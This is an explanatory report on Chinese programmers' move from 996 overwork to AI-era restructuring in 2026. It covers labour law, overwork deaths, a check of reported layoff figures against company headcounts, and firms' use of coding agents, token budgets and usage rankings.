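# From 996 Overwork to AI Replacement: Layoffs Among China's Tech Workers in 2026

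## What was the 996 schedule, and what did programmers get in return for it?

The 996 schedule means working from 9 am to 9 pm, six days a week. Many Chinese internet and software companies adopted it in the 2010s, and programmers who worked it could expect high pay and career advancement in return. In 2026 a number of these companies cut staff while handing more of their programming to artificial intelligence (AI). IANS's *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026), a short item from an Indian news agency, reported that programmers who had put up with years of overwork were now losing their jobs to AI tools. The terms they worked under had been getting worse since well before AI could do much programming.

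### The hours and the law

Twelve hours on six days make 72 hours. If two hours a day go to meals and rest, the week comes to 60.

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994) allows up to eight hours of work a day and an average of up to 44 hours a week. The State Council (1995), China's cabinet, then set the standard week at 40 hours, and official summaries such as the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Working hours* (2023) give the same figure. News reports sometimes quote 44 because it is still in Article 36.

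An employer who wants longer hours than this must first consult the trade union and the workers. Overtime should then normally stay within one hour a day, or three for special reasons, and may not exceed 36 hours a month. At about 4.3 weeks a month, the cap allows a little over eight hours of overtime a week, making the longest lawful week about 48 hours. A 996 worker who takes two hours of breaks a day does 20 hours of overtime a week, or about 87 a month, which is 2.4 times the cap. If all twelve hours count as work, the monthly figure is about 139, nearly four times the cap. The schedule breaks the law because of its total hours, not its sixth day, since the law guarantees only one day off a week.

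Overtime is also expensive if a firm pays for it at the legal rates. The Labour Law sets these at 150 per cent of normal wages for extra hours on a working day, 200 per cent on a day off that the firm does not make up later, and 300 per cent on a public holiday. Under the 60-hour version of 996, ten extra hours from Monday to Friday earn 15 hours' pay and ten hours on Saturday earn 20, so the firm owes 35 hours' wages on top of the ordinary 40, or almost 90 per cent extra. This helps to explain why so many disputes about 996 have been about money. A firm can apply to the labour authorities for a different system of hours if the nature of its work requires one, but it cannot exempt itself by writing 996 into a contract.

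### From 996.ICU to the court's ten cases

The classified-advertising site 58.com openly announced a 996 schedule in September 2016. In March 2019, Chinese programmers organised a protest through a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The name came from a developers' joke that anyone who works 996 risks ending up in an intensive care unit, according to Michigan Public's *Employers Can't Require People To Work 72 Hours A Week* (2021). The page began as a list of companies that used the schedule. Within two weeks, some 200,000 GitHub users had starred it, and supporters had written a software licence that barred 996 companies from using any code released under it. Several Chinese web browsers, including Tencent's and Alibaba's, blocked the page.

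Jack Ma, the co-founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba, defended 996 as a "huge blessing", a phrase that BusinessWorld was still quoting in 2025, and argued that nobody succeeds without extra effort and time. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, objected that one could praise hard work without forcing 996 on people.

In early January 2021, news broke that a 22-year-old employee of the shopping platform Pinduoduo had collapsed and died a few days earlier after a run of very long shifts. Colleagues said they regularly worked more than 300 hours a month. That August, the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry jointly published ten cases on overtime. In one, an employer fired a courier named Zhang during his probation for refusing to work 996, and an arbitration panel awarded him a month's salary, 8,000 yuan (about $1,237). In another, a man named Li, who worked around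 300 hours a month, died of a heart attack near the end of a twelve-hour night shift. The media company where he worked and the staffing firm that had sent him there both had to compensate his family.

The press took this as a ban. McGregor (2021), in *The end of '996'?*, reported that the two bodies had declared the 996 culture illegal, which was true, although the hours had always broken the Labour Law. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021), an analysis on a specialist blog, the ten were "typical cases", edited summaries that arbitration panels and lower courts must consult but need not follow. Nobody expected them to end overwork, but they did settle points that had produced inconsistent decisions. L&E Global's *China* (2021) reports that a worker may refuse overtime beyond the legal maximum, a written promise to forgo overtime pay is void, and a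 firm cannot deny that overtime took place just because the worker skipped its internal approval procedure. These rules help workers who are willing to sue, but an award of 8,000 yuan gives a large company little reason to change its hours.

### How far practice changed

Some firms did change their schedules. In November 2021, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved to working 10 am to 7 pm, five days a week. Yet in February 2022, a 28-year-old ByteDance employee named Wu died after falling ill at the company gym. China Labour Bulletin's *Attempts to regulate overtime work at China's tech giants* counted his death as the third that month with a reported link to overwork.

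A second round of reform came in 2025. At the drone maker DJI, human resources managers walked through the building and told people to leave by 9 pm, according to employees' posts described in *Companies take actions against excessive overtime* (Cheng, 2025). The State Council had just told local authorities to supervise illegally long hours more closely. KrASIA's *“996” no more?* gave a commercial motive: growth in the tech sector had slowed, and firms had to rethink the hours they once imposed. DJI had already stopped paying for late-night taxis at the end of 2023. The reform was modest, since a programmer who starts at 9 am and stays until the 9 pm limit still works the twelve-hour day of the 996 schedule.

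By August 2026 at least one famous company, the AI developer DeepSeek, was presenting itself as the opposite of 996. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told his staff that the firm had no overtime and no performance targets because research needs a relaxed environment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* (2026). This is an employer's description of his own research laboratory, so it is weak evidence of the hours ordinary programmers work elsewhere.

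National figures suggest that working hours have fallen slightly. 田 (2026), in *中国人每周平均工作时间又降了，但原因并不单纯*, an article for the business newspaper Economic Observer, reported that the average week at Chinese enterprises stopped rising in 2025 after nine years of increases. It was between 48 and 48.3 hours in each of the first five months of 2026, compared with 48.7 or more in 16 of the 24 months of 2023 and 2024. These averages cover every industry, so they don't show how programmers' hours changed. Even after the decline, the average employee was working about the legal maximum. Several experts told the newspaper that the statistics miss hidden overtime, such as answering work messages at home.

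Most of the experts in the same article attributed the decline more to the weak economy than to stricter enforcement or exporters' worries about European rules on forced labour, though both played some part. Dong Baohua, a legal scholar who helped draft the Labour Law, said that when business is good, firms usually lengthen existing staff's hours and only later hire more people. When business turns bad, they stop hiring, then cut overtime, and lay people off if no recovery comes. On this account, a shorter week can be an early warning of layoffs.

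### Pay, prestige and the middle class

For years, a job at one of the big technology companies was a "golden ticket" for ambitious young people, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts* (2025). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance drew graduates from the leading universities, and the sector offered a route into the middle class. IANS reported on 17 August 2026 that China's software and information technology services employed 8.09 million people in 2021 and that the country had more than seven million software engineers, but gave no year for the second figure. The two groups overlap only in part, because software companies also employ salespeople and accountants, and many engineers write code for banks or carmakers. Neither figure shows how many people worked 996 hours.

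Gao Guanghui's career is one example of the bargain. He grew up in a poor family in Henan province and collected rubbish for pocket money as a child, according to NDTV. He went to university in the southern city of Guangzhou, stayed on as a software developer, and in 2019 joined a subsidiary of CVTE, a listed maker of interactive displays. He and his wife bought a flat there, splitting the deposit and borrowing from relatives and friends. When the company made him a department manager in 2021, his monthly pay rose from 12,000 to 16,000 yuan (about $2,300), according to *32-year-old software developer dies of overwork* in RealTime Mandarin, a newsletter for learners of Chinese that draws on the local press. Staff at the largest firms could take on much larger debts. Wu, the ByteDance employee who died in 2022, left a mortgage of 21,000 yuan a month.

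Most people in China who work these hours get no such bargain. *Overwork Without Premium* (Ouyang, 2026) uses eleven waves of a national survey, covering 36,282 workers outside farming between 2006 and 2023. It finds that long hours remained most common among manual, service and self-employed workers. The 996 controversy suggests that overwork had become a habit of well-paid professionals, as it did in the United States, but the survey shows no such shift. People who overworked put in two-thirds more hours than comparable workers but earned no more over the year, so they earned much less per hour. These findings describe the whole economy, and well-paid programmers can still be an exception. They do suggest that salary and prospects, rather than long hours, set programmers apart from cooks and delivery riders, and that programmers who lose the salary lose most of what they got for those hours.

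### The death of Gao Guanghui

The IANS item of 8 August mentions an unnamed programmer who collapsed at 32 and whose death caused outrage online. The description fits Gao, who died on Saturday 29 November 2025.

His wife described his schedule as "995.5", meaning 9 am to 9 pm on weekdays and half of Saturday. On the Friday before he died, he worked until 10 pm. The next morning he got up early to finish something urgent, and his wife found him collapsed in his chair at home. At 10:48, while doctors were trying to save him, somebody added him to a work chat group, and at 11:15 a group member asked him to deal with an order. The hospital pronounced him dead at 1 pm. Eight hours later a message arrived about an urgent task for Monday. The story spread across Chinese social media in January 2026.

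Red Star News's *32岁程序员周末猝死后的200余天* (2026) sets out the evidence on both sides of the legal fight that followed the sudden death of Gao, a 32-year-old programmer. In his last working week, Gao got home between 9:38 pm and 10:47 pm. His messages to his wife show that he left the office at 1:25 am one night in July 2025 and was nearly home at 2:16 am one night in October. His widow could not get into his work account, so she went through more than 7,000 call records to reconstruct his hours. The company produced records of the leave he had taken and six travel bonuses it had paid him to argue that it had never denied him rest.

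In February 2026 the district labour bureau ruled Gao's death a "deemed" work injury. The family's lawyer explained in 光明网's *程序员加班猝死家属诉公司丢失遗物 索赔与尊重成焦点* (2026), a report from the state news site Guangming Online, that the term covers harm the authorities treat as a work injury out of fairness, even though it is hard to prove that the work directly caused it. The ruling therefore entitles the family to benefits, about 1.16 million yuan by the national formula, without establishing that overwork killed him. The company and its union had already paid the family 450,000 yuan as "humanitarian support". Gao's widow wants to return that money and have the agreement behind it annulled. In a separate suit the family is claiming 100,000 yuan from the company for mental distress, and the widow says she aims to establish that the company bore some responsibility. The court heard the suit on 8 July 2026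 and gave no verdict that day, according to 大河报's *32岁程序员加班猝死，妻子替夫维权案开庭* (2026), a report in a Henan newspaper.

Other families have not got that far. 九派新闻 (Jiupai News) reported in *程序员上班打卡后在厕所猝死* (2026) that a 39-year-old programmer in Shenzhen, given the pseudonym Xing Zhi, died in a toilet at his company's building on the morning of 23 April 2026. His car's dashboard camera showed that he usually left work about three hours late. The city's labour bureau refused to recognise his death as a work injury, and an official told his widow that he had clocked in but had neither gone to his desk nor started work. Gao, by contrast, was working when he collapsed, although he was at home on a Saturday. Both decisions seem to have depended on what the man was doing when he collapsed, not on the months of overtime before it. Xing's widow has applied for a review.

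### The 35-year threshold and the layoffs of 2021 to 2024

Even a programmer who stayed healthy could not count on the arrangement lasting. Chinese tech firms have long been reluctant to hire or keep staff over about 35, and labour economists told Caixin that companies use this "35-year threshold" to limit promotions and choose whom to dismiss. Somebody who starts work at 22 reaches it in thirteen years, with much of a typical mortgage still to pay. In September 2024 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, wrote to all staff that people born after 1985 and 1990 should fill most management posts within four years. At Tencent, signals began in 2022 that one team's average age was too high. The following year the company dismissed a 45-year-old employee, whom Caixin calls Wu Yu, six months after awarding him stock options.

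By then the whole industry was shrinking its workforce in the name of "cost reduction and efficiency". Chinese firms rarely say "layoffs" and prefer *youhua*, "optimisation". Baidu, the search company, ended 2024 with 35,900 employees, 21 per cent below its 2021 peak. Tencent shrank from 108,436 employees in 2022 to 105,417 in 2023, then grew to 110,558 in 2024. Alibaba had the largest drop of the three, from 254,941 in March 2022 to 124,320 in March 2025, but largely because it sold a chain of hypermarkets and no longer counted the shop workers as employees.

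The job losses affected workers' lives even where the totals are misleading. When ByteDance closed an entire project in 2022, an operations worker who lost her job later drove for a ride-hailing service. Students noticed, and in a 2024 survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin, 73.1 per cent of new graduates wanted to work for the government or a state-owned company. Only 12.5 per cent preferred a private firm, half the share in 2020.

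AI cannot explain much of this. Companies were already in the habit of cutting staff, starting with older workers, before AI systems that could complete a whole programming task came into wide use in 2025. Until then, programmers had tools that suggested the next few lines of code and, from late 2022, chatbots.

### Coding agents, tokens and Skills

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it act on a computer. A programmer types a request, such as adding the option to pay in instalments to an online shop. The agent reads the existing code, makes a plan and edits the files. It then runs the program, reads any error messages and corrects the code, repeating this until the tests pass or it gets stuck. The programmer's job shifts from writing code to describing what it should do and checking the result.

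A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers measure use in tokens and usually charge by them. An agent keeps rereading its instructions, the relevant code and the record of its earlier steps as it works, so one task can use far more tokens than a conversation with a chatbot. A firm can therefore see from its token bill how heavily each team uses AI, but not whether anything useful came of it.

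A Skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can reuse for one kind of task, such as the checks a particular company wants before it releases a new version of its app. Someone who knows the job writes the steps down once, and any colleague's agent can then follow them. Part of what an experienced employee knows is then in a file, which the company keeps when the employee leaves.

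## What did the August 2026 report claim, and do its numbers hold up?

IANS's report of 8 August 2026 centers on the claim that five big Chinese internet companies cut 130,000 employees in 18 months. That figure doesn't hold up as a count of layoffs. About half of it appears to be the fall in Alibaba's workforce during 2025, which happened mainly because Alibaba sold two chains of shops along with their staff. Company headcounts are also a poor way to tell whether programmers lost their jobs.

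### Three items from one newspaper

IANS carried the story three times that summer, each time summarising an article in the *Daily Mirror*, a Sri Lankan newspaper. The first, *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (a lakh is 100,000), came out on 9 July. It named the five firms as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and the food-delivery group Meituan, and criticised the Chinese Communist Party for keeping silent about the job losses.

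The 8 August item focused more on programmers. IANS now reported that one AI agent can do the work of 100 people, that 50 programmers equal 5,000, and that the average age at some tech giants is 27.5. The 17 August item added employment statistics and personal cases, including a 45-year-old who lost a job at Alibaba after 22 years and a programmer with a master's degree who had been out of work for six months.

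IANS gave no titles or authors for the *Daily Mirror* articles, cited no company filing, and named none of the experts or workers, so readers can't trace the claims to a document or a witness. The personal cases may well be true, but they can't support a total of 130,000.

The July item also gives inconsistent periods for the job losses. It first reports "nearly" 130,000 over the past year, then "more than" 130,000 over 18 months. In July, IANS reported that JD.com, an online retailer, planned to cut about 12,000 jobs, while the August report said the company had already laid off "thousands". The July item also reported cuts of 30 to 50 per cent in some divisions, singling out travel, content and e-commerce support, none of which is mainly a programming department. The August report used the same total of 130,000 in a story about AI replacing programmers.

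### How the claim spread

Part of the story circulated well before July. On 20 March 2026, torre.news' *Alibaba workforce shrinks 34% in 2025* (2026) reported the fall in Alibaba's staff and explained in its opening sentence that the company had been disposing of "peripheral holdings" to concentrate on AI. IANS's July item gives the same 34 per cent figure but omits the disposals. In June, Wong's *Unemployment In China Skyrockets As Tech Giants Slash Jobs* (2026), published by the Thai news site Chiang Rai Times, described a "massive unemployment wave" across China.

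The 130,000 figure also appears in a monitor of harm caused by AI, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry, *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption*, covers the same five firms and 18 months as IANS's July item and gives roughly the same total. An AI system wrote the summary from news coverage, and the page carries a warning that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

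In a July item, IANS attributed the cuts to both AI and corporate restructuring. The OECD entry described them as "primarily due to rapid AI adoption and automation". The system then classified them as an "AI incident", the monitor's category for harm that has already happened, on the grounds that the layoffs were a direct consequence of AI. The published reasoning relies on the news story's account of the cause without testing it, so readers who find the number under the OECD's name could easily mistake the repeated claim for independent confirmation.

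Indian outlets also reprinted the IANS items without adding evidence. Telangana Today (2026) ran the July one, and the web portal Prokerala ran the August one.

### The shops that Alibaba sold

Alibaba reported 194,320 employees at the end of December 2024 and 128,197 a year later. That is a fall of 66,123, or 34 per cent, so IANS's figures for Alibaba are correct as a change in headcount.

The whole fall took place in the first three months of 2025. On 31 March Alibaba had 124,320 employees, exactly 70,000 fewer than in December 2024, and the number rose by 3,877 over the rest of the year. Alibaba completed the sale of two retail businesses in that first quarter. The private equity firm DCP bought control of the hypermarket operator Sun Art, and a group led by the clothing company Youngor bought the department store operator Intime.

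A company's headcount includes the employees of its consolidated subsidiaries, the businesses it controls and whose accounts it combines with its own. When it sells a subsidiary, those employees leave the total even if they keep their jobs. A cashier at a Sun Art hypermarket could have kept the same job after Alibaba sold Sun Art and still be part of Alibaba's 34 per cent "reduction", although she was neither laid off nor replaced by AI.

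The 70,000 is a net figure that counts both hires and departures, so Alibaba may have dismissed some office staff in the same quarter. But its headcount has grown since mid-2025, from 123,711 that June (Caixin's *In Depth*, 2025) to 131,462 in March 2026 and 132,165 in June 2026 (Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results*, 2026). IANS wrote that the five firms had trimmed nearly 130,000 jobs "over the past year", but Alibaba, the largest contributor to that total, had gained 8,454 employees in the preceding twelve months.

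IANS also quoted the *Daily Mirror* as finding these layoffs especially unsettling because profits were growing. But Alibaba's profits were down at the time. In the June quarter of 2026, its operating income was 57 per cent lower than a year earlier and its net income 75 per cent lower. Profit recovered afterwards, with adjusted net profit up 92 per cent in the September quarter, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Securities Times (证券时报).

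### Where the 130,000 may have come from

IANS's July item only partly accounts for the total, giving about 66,000 for Alibaba and nearly 10,000 for Baidu. That leaves about 54,000 for Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan, but the item gives no figure for any of them. The remainder is equal to almost half of Tencent's workforce at the end of 2024. It cannot include the 12,000 at JD.com, because JD.com is not one of the five firms and those cuts were only planned.

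The figure of "more than 130,000" for five companies over 18 months may come from Alibaba alone. Alibaba had 254,941 employees in March 2022, when it still owned the shops, and 123,711 in June 2025, a drop of 131,230 over more than three years. Somebody could have taken that figure from an article about the whole industry and applied it to the five companies. This is a guess, and the match may be a coincidence.

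The Baidu figure has a similar problem. Baidu's staff fell by 21 per cent, or about 9,500 people, between 2021 and the end of 2024. That is close to the "nearly 10,000" in IANS's item, but those losses came before the 18 months began. Cutting nearly 10,000 people after the end of 2024 would have removed more than a quarter of Baidu's remaining staff.

The table sets out how much depends on the choice of dates.

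| Company | Period | Employees at start | Employees at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | March 2022 to June 2025 | 254,941 | 123,711 | −131,230 |
| Alibaba | December 2024 to December 2025 | 194,320 | 128,197 | −66,123 |
| Alibaba | December 2024 to June 2026 | 194,320 | 132,165 | −62,155 |
| Alibaba | June 2025 to June 2026 | 123,711 | 132,165 | +8,454 |
| Tencent | 2022 to 2024 | 108,436 | 110,558 | +2,122 |
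| Baidu | 2021 peak to end of 2024 | about 45,400 | 35,900 | about −9,500 |

Only the Alibaba figures cover the 18 months in question. The totals for Tencent and Baidu stop just as that period begins, so they don't show how headcount changed afterwards. Checking the rest of the claim would require later headcounts for Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, which report their staff numbers as listed companies. ByteDance, the fifth firm, is privately owned and files no such accounts, so outsiders have to rely on what the company or its employees choose to disclose.

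Large layoffs at those four firms therefore remain possible. But without Alibaba's 66,123, the four would need to have cut about 64,000 people between them to reach even half the total IANS reported.

### The 12,000 and the average age of 27.5

IANS gave no date, department or source for the 12,000 planned cuts at JD.com. Layoffs there are not a new subject, and *Why Some of China's Hottest Tech Companies Are Cooling Off* (Chandler, 2019) discussed the company's difficulties in April 2019. The undated number could come from an earlier round of layoffs, though IANS's text neither confirms nor rules this out. It should not count as evidence of layoffs in 2026 until someone traces it to the company or to a report with named sources.

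The average age of 27.5 is even harder to use, because IANS gave it for "some tech giants" without naming them. If correct, it still wouldn't show that companies were pushing out older staff, since a firm can lower its average age by hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. Showing that older programmers were losing their jobs would require the ages of those who left, or at least the same firm's age distribution in two different years. There is better evidence than this number that Chinese tech firms are reluctant to keep people past 35.

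The July item also cites unnamed experts who estimate that AI puts about 70 million Chinese jobs, or 9.6 per cent of the workforce, at high risk. This is a forecast for the whole economy, so it can't be used to count people who have already lost their jobs.

### What a headcount leaves out

Alibaba's headcount growth doesn't show that its programmers were safe, because the total in its results announcement also covers researchers, salespeople and supermarket staff. Alibaba reported 703 more employees for the June quarter of 2026. A company that dismissed 3,000 programmers and hired 3,703 people to pack groceries would report the same increase.

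The example is invented, but Alibaba was expanding in businesses that need other kinds of workers. Its supermarket chain, Freshippo, was opening in smaller cities and counties, and revenue from its quick-delivery business, which includes Freshippo, rose by 45 per cent over the year. The company also spent more on research and development staff, which could mean more engineers, better-paid ones or both. In the same quarter it merged its Chinese and international e-commerce groups. Such mergers often leave two people doing the same job, and if some of them were laid off, hiring elsewhere would have hidden the cuts.

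Delivery work also distorts comparisons between companies. JD.com employs many of its couriers directly, so hiring more of them can outweigh any cuts to its software teams in its total headcount. Most of Meituan's riders are casual workers or work through outside agencies, so they don't count as employees, and its headcount follows the number of office staff more closely.

The largest gap is contractors, who work for a tech company but are formally employed by an outside firm. The tech company usually leaves them out of its published headcount. Caixin reported in November 2025 that the tech giants were increasingly relying on contractors as they cut costs, and that some of these workers faced "soft dismissal", which left them with uncertain status. If a company stops using 500 contract programmers, its headcount does not change, but if it replaces 500 of its own programmers with contractors,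 its headcount falls by 500 even though people are still writing the code. The published total can therefore understate the loss of programming work in one year and overstate it in another.

Many layoffs are also too small to see in figures this large. Fortune (2026) described a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. A cut of that size would lower Alibaba's headcount by just over 0.1 per cent, which is fewer people than it added in the June quarter. Dozens of such cuts could happen across the industry without causing a collapse like the one IANS described, and finding them takes reporting from inside the companies.

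## How did firms reorganise engineering work around AI tools?

Employees of China's big internet companies describe a similar sequence of events in 2026. Early in the year, executives told everyone to use AI. Managers then began measuring how much each person used it, and by June several firms were merging programming jobs that had been separate for years. The companies have published little about this, so most of the detail comes from individual employees, some using pseudonyms, who could describe their own team but not the whole firm.

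### Orders from the top

In March 2026 Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive, told his senior managers that AI agents had impressed him more than ChatGPT had, and that AI was bound to change how companies organise themselves. According to *AI 砍掉的第一批大厂人* (2026), a report on that summer's layoffs by the technology news site 36Kr, Meituan then held a company-wide online meeting and urged every employee to install a "lobster" and write up as much of their daily work as possible as reusable Skills.

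The lobster is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out office tasks on its user's computer. It became so popular that a "lobster market" appeared outside Baidu's headquarters, pictured in Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). OpenClaw is not mainly a programming tool, and Meituan's instruction applied to both engineers and staff who deal with restaurants and shops.

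Programmers' habits changed quickly. 晚点LatePost's *AI 写了 90% 代码，大厂程序员的煎熬时刻* (2026) draws on interviews with more than ten programmers, including Li Hao, a back-end engineer who has written server software at Meituan and elsewhere for over a decade. Some of his colleagues had distrusted AI-written code, but within two weeks of management's push, many were using it routinely. Li also repeated a story then circulating at the company that Wang had told managers the water had risen and everyone had better learn to swim.

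Meituan's teams had to look for procedures they could standardise, knowledge they could turn into Skills and products they could build with AI. A demo that didn't yet work was acceptable because it showed the team had tried. Li said he would have coped better with a clear decision than with having to find a new link between his work and AI every day.

Some firms made AI use compulsory. In February the software company Kunlun Tech required all its technical staff to use OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and to raise their efficiency by at least half. The bottom 5 to 20 per cent faced dismissal if they fell short. This account comes from *大厂卷AI，打工人买单* (2026), a commentary rather than first-hand reporting. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service, forbade its staff to write documents or take notes without AI, according to Vista's magazine article *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026).

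Executives often asked for things the tools couldn't deliver. Jiang Ling, who works in operations at Alibaba's domestic shopping business, told 36Kr that her superiors wanted AI to inspect every product on the platform and predict which ones would suddenly become bestsellers. The platform handles tens of millions of products a day, far more than her team's staff and token budget could cover. Her team tested a few hundred thousand instead, and the predictions were usually poor. She felt unable to tell her bosses the idea was unrealistic.

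### Which tools, and who paid for them

Programmers used Chinese coding tools such as ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder, as well as American ones, of which Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are mentioned most often. Many people used several at once. A ByteDance product manager called Xiaoqi in Caijing Gushihui's *用了AI，大厂牛马更累更卷了* (2026) started her day by setting tasks for four AI tools. She used Aime, an in-house assistant with access to the company's internal network, to analyse the results of product experiments, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao to rewrite database queries. She also used ChatGPT for advice on difficulties with colleagues, and the fourth tool was Claude Code.

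Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Employees of Baidu and ByteDance were still using Claude Code in 2026. Early that year, Li Chuan, a front-end engineer at Baidu, found that it finished a complicated request in two or three exchanges, while some Chinese models took five or six. In April the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which Li considered good enough to replace Claude and much cheaper. After that, restrictions on American models were less of an obstacle for Chinese firms that wanted their programmers to use agents.

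Cost was the more common limit. Large companies gave employees an allowance for tokens, and the amount depended on the employer and the job.

| Company and staff | Allowance in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent, cloud division, at its peak | $2,000 a month, and double on a reasonable request |
| Tencent, Hunyuan language-model team | about 7,000 yuan ($1,000) a month |
| Alibaba, product and development staff | about 8,000 yuan ($1,150) a month |
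| ByteDance, product and development staff | unlimited use of internal tools; half the cost of outside ones, up to $1,000 a year |
| ByteDance, other staff | the same, up to $300 a year |
| Ant Group, non-technical staff | $200 to $300 a month |

The Tencent cloud figure comes from 36Kr and the others from Caijing Gushihui, which took most of them from the Economic Observer. Programmers at small companies often had no token allowance. Vista reported that some paid for tokens from their wages, spending 500 to 1,000 yuan a month for heavy use of Chinese models.

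By June the big firms were becoming less generous with AI tokens. *叫停Token排名、设定支出上限……巨头开始审视AI账单* (黄, 2026) cites employees' posts saying that Tencent had dropped its uniform token allowance and was assigning tokens according to the task. The article also reports that an engineer at the games company miHoYo set several agents to work together, and they ran up a bill of 2 million yuan in one night.

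### Token rankings, weekly reports and hourly logs

After telling everyone to use AI, managers wanted to know who was using it. They could not easily isolate AI's contribution to a project, but they could export a list of token totals in minutes. 虎嗅's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), a commentary, argues that firms used token totals as a substitute for measuring that contribution.

In April, an algorithm engineer at Alibaba unexpectedly received his department's token ranking for the previous month. He had come first with 17 billion tokens, and his department praised him publicly. His boss announced that annual targets and promotions would take the ranking into account.

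Xiaoqi, the ByteDance product manager, estimated that she used 500,000 to a million tokens a day. At the higher rate, she would need more than 46 years to match one person's monthly total of 17 billion. At $5 per million tokens, the list price 黄 gives for input to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that month's use would have cost $85,000, though Alibaba has cheaper models of its own. The next month's ranking never appeared, and the engineer guessed that his boss had realised the ranking was unreliable.

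The department soon tried to introduce a more intrusive system, in which employees would submit a report for every hour between 11 am and 6 pm. A plug-in attached to their AI agent would record their code and conversations and write the summary, which they could not edit. The next day a personnel officer talked the manager out of it, in what 36Kr describes as close to a quarrel.

Quieter forms of monitoring were more common. At Meituan, Chen Yujia, who works with merchants, had to add a section to her weekly report on what she had done more efficiently with AI and which of her Skills the rest of the department could use. Her manager tracked everyone's token use, although she said he didn't know what AI could do. A team at ByteDance included AI use in its managers' targets and had a website with continuously updated figures for each person and group. One executive at Alibaba's shopping business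 introduced a dashboard that showed all employees each other's numbers. A data engineer at another large technology company told Reuters that his manager had started ranking staff by token use in March and planned to link the results to reviews and promotion.

Employees adapted to having their token use counted. Some members of Tencent's cloud division lent colleagues the tokens they couldn't use up, because their boss questioned low totals. 第一财经's *全面拥抱AI后，大厂终于给Token“算账”了* (2026), a report in a business newspaper, quotes an employee, under the pseudonym Wang Hao, whose department of about 20 people spent 50,000 yuan on tokens in a month without a useful result. Each of them had built a personal workflow with a different tool, and the systems wouldn't connect when their manager tried to combine the results. The department started again with a single system that the company's own engineers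 built. Wang's colleagues were not programmers, but token rankings elsewhere rewarded the same heavy use.

### One feature under the old system and the new

Software development at the big companies used to resemble an assembly line, according to Time Weekly's *AI冲击下的码农群像* (2026). Suppose a hotel-booking app wants to let customers pay part of their bill with loyalty points.

Under the old system, a product manager wrote a document saying what the points were worth and what the customer should see, then asked for a place in the engineers' schedule. A designer drew the new screen. A back-end engineer wrote the server program that looked up the customer's points, took them off the bill and returned them if the customer cancelled. A front-end engineer wrote the part customers use, including the switch, the new total and the error messages. The two engineers had to agree on exactly how the phone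 and server would exchange data, and neither could finish without the other. A tester then tried to break the feature, perhaps by cancelling half a booking or pressing the button twice, and sent each fault back to the engineer responsible. The work took five people, who spent some of the time waiting for a slot or for one another.

Under the new system, product managers can begin by building a demo. Xiaoqi told Caijing Gushihui that product managers at ByteDance now make an attractive demo in three hours by describing what they want in ordinary language. The same job used to take a week in the engineering schedule. A demo isn't connected to real customers' accounts, so an engineer still has to build the feature properly.

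That engineer now does full-stack work, covering the front end, the back end and testing, and hands much of the coding to an agent. In Nanfengchuang's magazine feature *造物的反噬，AI率先终结程序员* (2026), Yu Min, a Chinese engineer at Amazon in Seattle, explained how his team does this. The engineer describes the requirement, and the agent reads the relevant code and asks about ten questions before writing anything. For the hotel app, it might ask what happens to points that expire between the booking and the cancellation. The agent then writes the server program, the screen and the tests, and corrects whatever fails. The engineer checks the result, tries unusual cases and sends it to a colleague for approval before release.

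The work left to engineers is mostly deciding what to build and checking the AI's output. Wang Guangyan (a pseudonym), a back-end engineer at a large internet company, used to spend 60 to 70 per cent of his day writing code and the rest on design, debugging and clarifying requirements. With AI the proportions have reversed, he told Jiemian for *程序员何处去？* (2026), its report on programmers' prospects. Zhou Ming, an algorithm engineer at the shopping app Dewu, has agents working on several requests at once and moves between them to correct their work. He compared himself to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who rarely steers but takes the blame for a crash.

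Passing work to colleagues can also become harder. Zhou's colleagues sometimes sent him AI-written code or documents that they hadn't checked. These looked finished but might run too slowly or fail to do what the business needed, and Zhou had to find the faults. In the old system, a back-end engineer who had written every line could at least explain the code.

Tencent's cloud division has automated bug fixing almost completely. When somebody reports a bug in one of its apps, an AI system writes a fix, and a programmer checks it and clicks a button to add it to the code. This saves a lot of routine work, but only about half of the fixes are correct, according to 36Kr, so programmers still have to check each one.

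### Merged jobs and smaller teams

In May 2026 Alibaba set up several groups in which front-end engineers, back-end engineers and testers all became full-stack engineers. Meituan began merging front-end and back-end development across the company in June. By then, employers were advertising some new programming jobs simply as "full-stack", 晚点LatePost reported.

Until this year, front-end and back-end engineering were separate careers. Algorithm and back-end engineers had the highest pay and status, followed by front-end engineers and then testers. AI can help front-end and back-end engineers do each other's work, and Time Weekly describes front-end engineers using it to write database code. But front-end engineers seem to have lost more of their work. Zhao Shu, who built pages for merchants at a Shanghai internet company, received fewer and fewer requests over two or three months, and none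 in her last month there, because the back-end engineers could now produce the pages themselves.

Part of the reason may be that a back-end engineer can judge a page by opening it and trying the buttons. A mistake in payment software may stay hidden until customers lose money, so a front-end engineer using AI to work on the server takes a bigger risk. Managers' opinions matter too. A personnel officer at an internet company told 36Kr that bosses were quick to conclude that front-end development and testing no longer required much skill.

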